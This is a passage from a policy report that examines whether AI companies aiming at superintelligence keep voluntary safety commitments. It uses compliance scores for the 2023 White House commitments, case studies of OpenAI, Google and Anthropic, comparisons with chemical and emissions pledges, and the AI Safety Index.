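The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers broke them down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text. For example, the commitment to study risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowered its trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with misuse of its products), advanced safety research, advanced privacy, and protected children. With 16 companies, this made 480 judgements. For each one, the researchers looked for evidence only in the company's own publications, not in leaks, news reports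 or outside analysis, and gave a point if they found enough. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so the scores leave out everything the companies did in 2025 and 2026.

The companies earned 251 of the 480 points, an average of 52 per cent.

| Company | Signed | Indicators met (of 30) | Overall score | Score for protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% | 67% |
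| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% | 67% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% | 0% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 14 | 47% | 0% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% | 0% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% |
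| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% | 0% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% | 0% |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies did worse at protecting them than at anything else they had promised, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven companies at zero. (The shorter conference version of the study gives slightly different averages, including 53.3 per cent overall.)

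The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 42.5 per cent. The September group had two fewer months to act, but both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off, so time probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, the July companies may be no more likely to keep their promises than the others, and may just have promised things they were already doing.

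The results also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers with companies and governments | 50% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges and teaching people about it | 35% |
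| Red-teaming, or attacking one's own models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92 per cent figure overstates how well companies kept this commitment. Many earned these points only because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Excluding this commitment lowers the overall average to 46 per cent.

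Commercial interest explains some of the rest. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would want customers to know anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government. They earned it by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

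### What a score of 52 per cent means

A zero in this study can mean that the company did nothing or that it published nothing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence of what they did. The study measures disclosed compliance and does not show how many of its 229 zeros are broken promises.

Companies have the best excuse for silence when it comes to protecting model weights, because describing their defences in detail would help thieves. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero also build few models of their own, so they had little to protect. But for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to earn the point, which suggests that the others could have said more without much risk.

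The scores can also be too generous, because a company may earn a point by describing a weak practice well. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, yet one of its whistleblowers told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said, as quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The same article cites Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work. He said in mid-2024 that OpenAI's rewards for reporting flaws didn't cover flaws in its models, although the commitments specifically did. OpenAI received full marks on this too, but it may have widened the scheme by the end of the year, or the scorers may have applied a gentler standard.

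Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly, because the wording allowed it. He therefore thought the companies had met more of their commitments than the study found, but he was more negative about the value of their compliance. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with Meta. They gave it the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, but noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

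The vague wording also made scoring harder. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76 per cent, then settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. They call this substantial agreement, but two people choosing between two scores at random would agree about half the time. Small differences in the table, such as the single point between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore mean very little.

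A company could have argued from the wording that some of the commitments did not apply to it. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so a company that signed it but never built such a model had promised almost nothing. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company on its leading model at the end of 2024.

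The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, since the companies might have done the same things without signing. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all 16 companies whether they would still keep their promises, and only some said that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments. The companies are still formally committed, although no one has ever had the job of checking whether they comply.

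By the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm that these companies had kept about half of their promises. This is a poor result for an industry that was asking for the public's trust. However, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose goals are among the most ambitious, scored highest, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers with enormous ambitions will break any agreement.

### Three promises under pressure

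An average over many small promises can hide what companies do when a promise becomes hard to keep. Three promises outside the White House commitments are better evidence of that.

**OpenAI's computing power.** On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, a problem it hoped to solve within four years. It said it would give this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. Computing power is about the scarcest resource an AI company has, and keeping the promise would leave OpenAI with less of it for training and running products.

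In May 2024, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

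OpenAI, however, said when it dissolved the team that it was spreading the work across its research groups. After American senators asked whether it would honour the pledge, it replied in the summer of 2024 that it had always meant the 20 per cent to cover several years of safety work across the company, not just one team's work. Altman publicly repeated that OpenAI was committed to this. OpenAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the computing power together.

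The new reading made the promise easier to keep, because almost any work on product safety could count towards it. But it also made the promise larger, since 20 per cent of all the company's computing power is much more than 20 per cent of what it had secured by July 2023. Without published figures, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI is on course to meet either target. The original four years run until July 2027, so a slow start did not by itself break the promise. However, on the most natural reading of the original words, OpenAI abandoned the promise within a year, when it dissolved the team that was to use the computing power.

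**Google and weapons.** In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published principles listing what it would not build, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

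The pledge seems to have been one reason Google withdrew that October from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required certifications, so the principles may not have decided the matter. Critics later argued that Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government came too close to military work.

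On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list of forbidden uses. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

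Google kept its principles public for more than six years and withdrew one of them openly rather than breaking it in secret. Its explanation is still useful evidence for pessimists, because the company cited a contest between political systems to justify dropping a limit. An observer who took this ideology seriously would have had some reason to expect the change. But the military market for AI had also grown a great deal since 2018, and a company that only wanted the revenue would have had reason to give the same explanation.

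**Anthropic and the Pentagon.** Anthropic sold its models to the US Department of Defense under a contract worth up to $200 million that limited how the military could use them. Early in 2026, the department demanded that the company allow every lawful use. Anthropic refused to give up two limits, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on weapons that select and attack targets without any human involvement. On 26 February, Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

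The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. His defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would declare the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally meant for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. This threatened Anthropic's sales to other military contractors as well as the original contract. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to do the same in a parallel case.

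Amodei defended the limits on the grounds that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon said that it did not want to use the models for either purpose, but that a supplier should not be able to decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. By the Pentagon's account, the dispute was about who sets the limits, and the limits themselves might never have affected how it used the models.

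Amodei's refusal is a good example of a costly signal, because a company that cared only about the contract would have given way. But Anthropic also benefited from the dispute, which brought it a great deal of favourable attention, and its Claude app went to the top of Apple's download chart in the United States. The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic generally keeps promises that hurt its business, since only two days earlier it had dropped its promise to pause development in certain circumstances.

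### Chemical plants and carbon targets

Chemical manufacturers are not known for wanting to transform the human condition. If they also break voluntary promises, then AI companies' broken promises are weaker evidence that this ambition is to blame.

In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on pollution, accidents and worker safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

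Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law has required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members up to 1996 without relying on what the firms said about the programme. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some firms will join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

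Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013 using data up to 2001. They estimated that joining the programme raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants that stayed out. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced industrial accidents by about two-thirds. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and makes the news, while few people notice a small rise in emissions. The association later required members to obtain independent certification.

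Climate targets with fixed deadlines are one test of whether companies keep their promises. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped reporting on the target, so their results are unknown.

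The share of companies that kept their promise depends on how we count those 320. It is 61 per cent if silence counts as failure, as it does in the study of the White House commitments, and 88 per cent if we leave the silent companies out. The true figure is probably in between, because a company about to miss a target has more reason to go quiet than one about to meet it. Some companies may also have met their targets only because the pandemic shut down much of their business in 2020.

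The companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found press coverage of only three of the 88 failures, and no significant reaction from investors. When the companies first announced the targets, they had received more favorable press coverage and higher environmental ratings. Whatever its goals, a company in this position gains by promising a lot and can expect few people to check later whether it kept its promises.

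These figures are not directly comparable with the 52 per cent for AI companies, because the promises differ in difficulty and the researchers measured them differently. But the same kinds of failure appear in all three industries. Ambition may make AI companies worse than others at keeping promises, but we can explain their record without it.

### What the kept promises have in common

The promises that companies kept were mostly precise. Anthropic's limits named two uses, and both sides knew when the Pentagon was asking to remove them. OpenAI's promise included a number and a four-year period but did not specify how much of the computing would come in each year or what work would count, which let the company later reinterpret it without formally retracting anything. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, but the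 indicator was worded so loosely that it is hard to know what the other 14 companies had failed to do.

Outsiders could also check most of these promises. If Anthropic had changed its terms, the Pentagon would have seen the change in the contract. But no outsider could measure how OpenAI divided its computing power, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people close to the team talked to a journalist.

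Many of the kept promises were also easy to keep. Reporting a model's abilities takes a company almost no effort, and every signatory did it. Companies were more likely to keep a difficult promise if the public was likely to notice a breach, as with accidents at chemical plants. Google made its pledge during a public revolt by its staff and withdrew it almost seven years after the revolt. Anthropic faced its decision while the industry was watching.

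This pattern comes from a handful of cases that people remember because they were dramatic, and it is easier to find reasons once we know how each case ended. The link between precise wording and kept promises may also be partly an illusion. Outsiders can confirm that a company kept a precise promise but can seldom confirm that it kept a vague one, so few vague promises will appear on any list of promises kept. Precise wording also makes broken promises easier to catch. And, as with shallow treaties, keeping an easy promise is little evidence of how a company would treat a demanding one.

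### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the government's new name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it faces no legal penalty. The signers acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

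Each company promised to set up internal controls that would monitor its models in training and in use, particularly for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and keep them from hacking into other systems. It also promised to empower an internal team to make sure the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this.

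CNA (2026) reported that officials met company representatives on 3 December and agreed dates for these steps. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. The last column of the table is a judgement about what outsiders could see, and is not part of the accord.

| Step | Date agreed | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | The announcement, but not necessarily the standards |
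| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Little, unless the company describes its powers and staff |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Whether the company says that the meeting took place |

The dates and the auditor are improvements on the 2023 commitments, which had no dates. But the companies agreed only to "aim" for the board review, so a company that missed it could say it had tried. They also set their own minimum standards, which could be low enough to meet without changing anything. The promise to empower an internal team resembles the 2023 commitment that 14 of the 16 companies showed no adequate evidence of keeping.

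If earlier promises are a guide, most of the companies will probably meet the December deadlines, because hiring an auditor is cheap for them and journalists will ask whether they have done it. That would be mildly reassuring, though a company could hire an auditor without intending to act on the advice. Missing the deadline would be more informative, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for failing to do something so easy.

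A better test will come when an auditor finds a fault that would delay a valuable product. The White House's milestones include no date for publishing the auditors' findings, so the public may never learn that such a test took place. If a company has still published nothing by February 2027, observers won't be able to tell whether it broke its promise or kept it without saying so, which is the same problem Wang and colleagues had with their scores of zero.

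## Whether companies that aim at superintelligence cooperate less

If aiming at superintelligence makes companies uncooperative, companies with that aim should do worse on safety than similar companies without it. The comparison is hard because almost every frontier company now declares such an aim, and the rest differ in many other ways. A strong effect should still be visible in at least some of the available measures.

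### Early surveys of AGI projects

Researchers began to compare developers' goals with their attitudes to safety when few people took AGI seriously. Baum tried to list every active AGI project in the world and found 45 (*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2017). Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched more widely and found 72, more than half of them at private companies (*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2020).

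For each project, the researchers read its publications and recorded its stated goals, such as benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge or making money, counting only explicit statements by the project's own members. They also sorted the projects by their engagement with safety. An "active" project had people working on AGI safety, a "moderate" one acknowledged the problem without working on it, and a "dismissive" one called concern about AGI safety misguided.

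In 2020, 38 of the 72 projects said they wanted to benefit humanity and 26 wanted to advance knowledge. Only three named profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies, and none named military advantage. 18 projects were active on safety, 12 were moderate and 4 were dismissive, while the other 38 had published too little for the researchers to tell. The results had hardly changed since 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the same method to the 70 projects they now knew had been running in 2017, and counted 16 as active on safety, 11 as moderate and 4 as dismissive.

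They also reported how many projects with each kind of goal were active or moderate on safety. The percentages are the author's own arithmetic.

| Stated goal | Projects | Active or moderate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Only to benefit humanity | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| Only to advance knowledge | 11 | 4 (36%) |
| None that the researchers could identify | 18 | 7 (39%) |

Contrary to the pessimistic inference, the projects with the grandest goal were the most likely to engage with safety. But the number of projects is tiny, and the gap would have closed if two more projects in the second row had engaged. The researchers also took the goals and the attitudes to safety from the same public material. A company that pays someone to write about benefiting humanity will probably have them write about safety too, so the pattern may partly reflect the quality of the projects' websites.

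OpenAI and DeepMind were already collaborating on safety research, and Americans took part in six of the nine projects that had Chinese involvement. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw "much potential for projects to cooperate on safety issues", partly because so many of them professed similar goals. They also found no government that seemed to be pursuing AGI aggressively for strategic advantage. These findings date from a time when most projects had about 15 full-time staff or fewer and developers had much less money at stake.

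A more basic limitation of the surveys is that they included only projects trying to build AGI. We can use them to check whether developers' attitudes to safety vary with their reasons for wanting AGI, but not to compare developers who want it with developers who don't.

### The White House scores, sorted by aim

Some of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 aim at AGI or superintelligence and others do not, so we can group their scores by aim. But it is hard to decide which companies had declared that aim by the end of 2024, when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence.

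OpenAI and Google had clearly declared the goal of building AGI, Google through DeepMind. Meta did too, but Mark Zuckerberg announced it only in January 2024, six months after the company signed. Anthropic belongs with them if Amodei's "powerful AI" counts as AGI, and it should, because he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Microsoft and Amazon are borderline. Fitzgerald and colleagues listed Microsoft's AI research group as an AGI project in 2020, and Amazon put "AGI" in the name of the team that builds its largest models, but neither company had made AGI its main declared purpose.

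The table gives the average score under three ways of sorting the companies. The sorting and the arithmetic are the author's own.

| Companies counted as aiming at AGI | Their average | Average of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Meta | 76% | 47% |
| The same and Anthropic | 77% | 44% |
| The same, Microsoft and Amazon | 74% | 39% |

Under the middle sorting, which seems the most natural, outsiders could confirm that companies aiming at AGI kept 77 per cent of their commitments, compared with 44 per cent for the others. The gap is large however we classify the borderline cases, but we can't conclude from it that wanting to build AGI makes a company more trustworthy.

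One reason is that officials drafted the commitments with frontier developers in mind. A company that mainly sells business software has little to say about protecting the weights of a frontier model or testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role.

The six companies in the bottom row were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum at the end of 2024. The Forum is an industry body that publishes technical advice, partly to help its members keep voluntary commitments. One of the 30 indicators was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks, and Wang and colleagues gave that point largely for membership in the Frontier Model Forum. Leaving out this indicator narrows the gap between the six and the rest by only about two percentage points, but the Forum's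 advice may have helped its members with other indicators.

Size is another possible explanation, since a large company can employ more people to document what it does. It can't be the whole explanation, because Nvidia and Apple are far larger than OpenAI or Anthropic and scored 50 and 13 per cent. (Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off.)

The fairest comparison is probably among the six members of the forum, which all build large models. The four that clearly aim at superintelligence averaged 77 per cent and the two borderline companies averaged 70 per cent, a difference of two indicators out of 30. Microsoft scored higher than Meta. With so few companies, this is not a detectable difference.

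The scores are therefore weak evidence against the claim that ambitious companies are unusually likely to break their promises. A pessimist could reply that the commitments required little of companies that were already testing their models, which is the problem Downs and colleagues found with shallow treaties.

### The Safety Index and the European code

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers both what companies promise and what they do, and its evidence is more recent. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and companies' answers to an optional questionnaire. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, before the White House Accord and the offers of restraint that followed in the autumn.

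Signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a separate measure of cooperation. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but the code is a way to comply with the EU's legally binding AI Act. The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. The table compares both measures for the companies in the Index, where the highest possible score is 4.3.

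| Company | Index score | Overall grade | Grade for existential safety | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Signed, as Google |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Refused |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | F | Not listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Not listed |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Signed the safety chapter only |
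| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Not listed |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Signed |

Eight of the nine companies have in some form declared AGI or superintelligence as an aim, and their scores range from 0.47 to 2.66. An aim they share can't explain differences that large.

The exception is Mistral, a French company that came last. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not believe in AGI and compared talk of it to religion. One company proves very little, but Mistral's case suggests why a modest aim doesn't necessarily make a developer careful. Believing in superintelligence tends to make both the prize and the danger look larger, so people who doubt that AI will ever become so powerful have less reason to prepare for it. The Future of Life Institute criticises Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks of frontier AI. In the illustration earlier in the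 report, actors who thought racing added little danger were the hardest to bring to an agreement.

The three companies with failing grades also all started in 2023, which might explain their scores better than their aims do. A new company trying to catch up has less money and time for safety work, and has had fewer years to publish any. With only nine companies, however, a pattern like this could easily arise by chance.

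The Index also contains reasons for pessimism. Its panel gave no company more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than people. So the companies did worst on the danger their own aims would create. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits. It calls the stated commitments of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", because their leaders' reassuring messages do not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

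The institute's campaigning may have affected the scores. A panel that considered the danger smaller might have graded every company more generously, though that would not obviously change their order. The Index may also favour companies that publish a lot over those that do careful work in private, because most of its evidence is public documents.

The European code has a different weakness as a measure of cooperation, because companies benefit from signing it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance another way. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing is therefore more like choosing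 a convenient way to obey a law than accepting a new limit.

Regulators still scrutinize companies that sign. The EU's AI Office has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, although both had signed every chapter.

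### Meta and xAI

Two statements from Meta in July 2025 seem at first to support the view that aiming at superintelligence leads companies to reject limits. On 18 July its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign the code, and twelve days later Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence for everyone".

But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have similar aims, and they signed the code. Kaplan said Meta refused because the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act it was supposed to implement. Meta also had an unusually bad relationship with the European Commission, which had fined it €200 million under a digital competition law in April 2025, so it may have objected to the regulator as much as to the rules.

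Meta has signed almost every other commitment that governments have asked it to sign, including the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord of 2026. None of these is enforceable, whereas the European code would be used by a regulator that can impose fines. This suggests that Meta will make promises as long as nobody can compel it to keep them. It does not show that Meta neglects safety. The panel ranked Meta fourth on the Index, up from sixth in the previous edition, and credited it with publishing a more detailed account of how it identifies risks.

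Meta could also expect closer scrutiny if it refused than if it signed. A choice is better evidence of a company's views when the company expects to be worse off for making it, so Meta's refusal is better evidence of what it thinks of European regulation than another company's signature is of what that company thinks.

xAI is harder to explain, because Elon Musk has warned about the dangers of AI for longer than almost any other executive. He signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, a few months before he announced xAI. In August 2024 he supported a California bill that would have made developers of large models test them for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed.

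On paper, xAI has cooperated with most efforts to limit those risks. It signed the Seoul commitments, the White House Accord, and the safety chapter of the European code. Its statement on signing the chapter began "xAI supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). It rejected the rest of the code, and Outlook Business (2025) reported that the company considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful.

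In practice, xAI's record is among the worst. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that linked the results of its tests to decisions about release. Its rank fell from fourth to seventh between the two latest editions. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into X, Musk's social network, after manipulated sexual images from xAI's Grok appeared there, some of them possibly of children. (The investigation comes under the EU's law on online platforms, and such images are a different problem from losing control of superintelligence.)

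Meta refused to sign the code's safety chapter but scored twice as high on the Index as xAI, which signed that chapter. Mistral signed the whole code and scored lower than either. Judging cooperation by signatures would rank these three companies in the reverse of their Index order.

xAI also shows that a belief in the danger is not enough to make a company careful. Musk apparently considers catastrophe a real possibility, but he may think that it is more likely if someone else wins. In the terms of the *Racing to the Precipice* model, this is high enmity, which makes cutting corners more tempting. Musk is suing or insulting several of his competitors at any given time, so this explanation is at least plausible.

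### When ideology did predict opposition

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. People with views like his are often called accelerationists because they think technology should advance as fast as possible. The manifesto has a section on enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle, which holds that people should prove a new technology is safe before they use it.

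Andreessen has reasons for this beyond profit. He believes that technology is the main source of growth, and that growth is the main source of nearly everything else people value. He expects AI to prevent deaths from disease and car accidents, so he thinks slowing it down will cause deaths that nobody will count. He compares this delay to murder in the manifesto. Delay can cause deaths even if that comparison is wrong, and advocates of caution often leave those deaths out of their arguments.

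He also distrusts the people who ask for rules. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published four months earlier, compares them to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported the American ban on alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought that drink was harmful, while the bootleggers expected to profit from selling it illegally. He argued that people who sincerely worry about AI likewise help large companies get rules that keep out small competitors. He didn't believe that AI would decide to kill people, since it is not alive and has no motives. He thought the greatest risk was that China would dominate AI instead of the United States.

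A reader of these essays in 2023 could have correctly predicted that Andreessen would fight safety rules. His firm campaigned in 2024 against the California bill that Musk supported. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in promised funding, which supports candidates who oppose what it considers excessive regulation of AI. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

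This is the best example in the AI industry of a declared ideology predicting conduct, but Andreessen had declared his opposition to the rules themselves. In the illustrative estimate earlier in the report, "We will sign no limit" was much better evidence about agreements than "We will build superintelligence first". Svensson found a similar difference between religious demands and religious identity in civil wars. We should expect little cooperation from an investor who calls precaution an enemy, but we can't infer anything from his statement about a developer that has only said it wants to build superintelligence.

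We would have made the same prediction from Andreessen's financial interests. His firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, and in many smaller companies that would find safety rules expensive. We can't separate the effect of his beliefs from that of his investments, because so far both have given him reason to act the same way. A better test would be his response to a rule that protected his investments but slowed AI down.

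Leading the Future says it does not oppose all regulation. It wants one national framework instead of different laws in 50 states. A single framework would be simpler for a small company to follow, but a group can call for national rules and still favor very weak ones, or block state laws for years while Congress fails to agree on a replacement. We could judge the group's sincerity by whether it supported a national bill with requirements like those of the RAISE Act.

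One of the group's largest donors, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, did not come from the accelerationist movement. He and his wife Anna gave it about $25 million in 2025, roughly as much as Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman said they wanted to support policies that favour American innovation. In 2023 Altman had told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, and an executive may disagree with his employer or prefer national licensing to state laws. Still, people who heard Altman ask for regulation would not have expected his closest colleague to help fund a campaign against a state legislator who had proposed some. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI align its public policy positions with its stated safety commitments.

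Meta also set up political groups in 2025 to oppose state laws on AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Brockman expect much the same technology and are both trying to build it, yet they funded opposite sides of the same political argument. We can infer from their donations which regulations they want, but we could not have inferred this from what they hope to build.

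### Chinese companies with the same aim

Several Chinese developers have declared the same aim as their American rivals but work under a very different government, so they offer another comparison. The 2020 survey of 72 projects included none of the three Chinese developers in the Index, and DeepSeek did not yet exist.

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has told Chinese interviewers that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told his company's annual conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Zhipu, which now uses the name Z.ai abroad, has long described AGI as its purpose.

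In December 2024 all three signed a set of safety commitments, along with 14 other Chinese companies. The AI Industry Alliance of China, a trade body with close ties to the government, organised the signing. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and research the safety of frontier systems. These commitments have much in common with the American ones of 2023 and are about as vague. The companies could claim to have kept most of them without publishing anything.

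They have in fact published little about the most serious risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the three had published a safety framework by June 2026, meaning a document that explains which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The details differ from one company to another:

- **Zhipu** was more open than the other two. The panel credited it with some safety research of its own and with preparations for handling incidents.
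- **Alibaba** disclosed more than its Chinese peers about how often its models behave in ways their developers did not intend. It has also released models that screen text for harmful content, which is useful but has little to do with losing control of superintelligence.
- **DeepSeek** received no credit for progress. It had added safety tests to the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, but these mostly concerned harmful answers. The South China Morning Post reported that month that DeepSeek was also testing its models privately for the ability to copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. It has not published the results.

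If the report of private tests was accurate, a company can score low because it didn't publish its safety work, even though it did some. Chinese companies, unlike American ones, must also have public chatbots assessed and registered with the authorities before release. The Future of Life Institute thinks their grades largely reflect this regulatory environment, and criticises them for "complete passivity" in leaving the hardest questions to the government. The state's rules were designed mainly to control what chatbots say, so even if Chinese companies cooperate by following the state's lead, as an executive there might argue, someone still has to decide what to do about a model that resists control.

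The Seoul commitments allow a direct comparison between Zhipu and its Western rivals. Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral all signed them, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Every signatory made a specific promise that anyone could check, which was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta met the deadline, while xAI had only a draft and finished it six months later. Zhipu and Mistral still had not kept the promise sixteen months after the deadline, when the Future of Life Institute was asking both for a full framework. Zhipu aims at AGI, while the head of Mistral says he doesn't believe in it.

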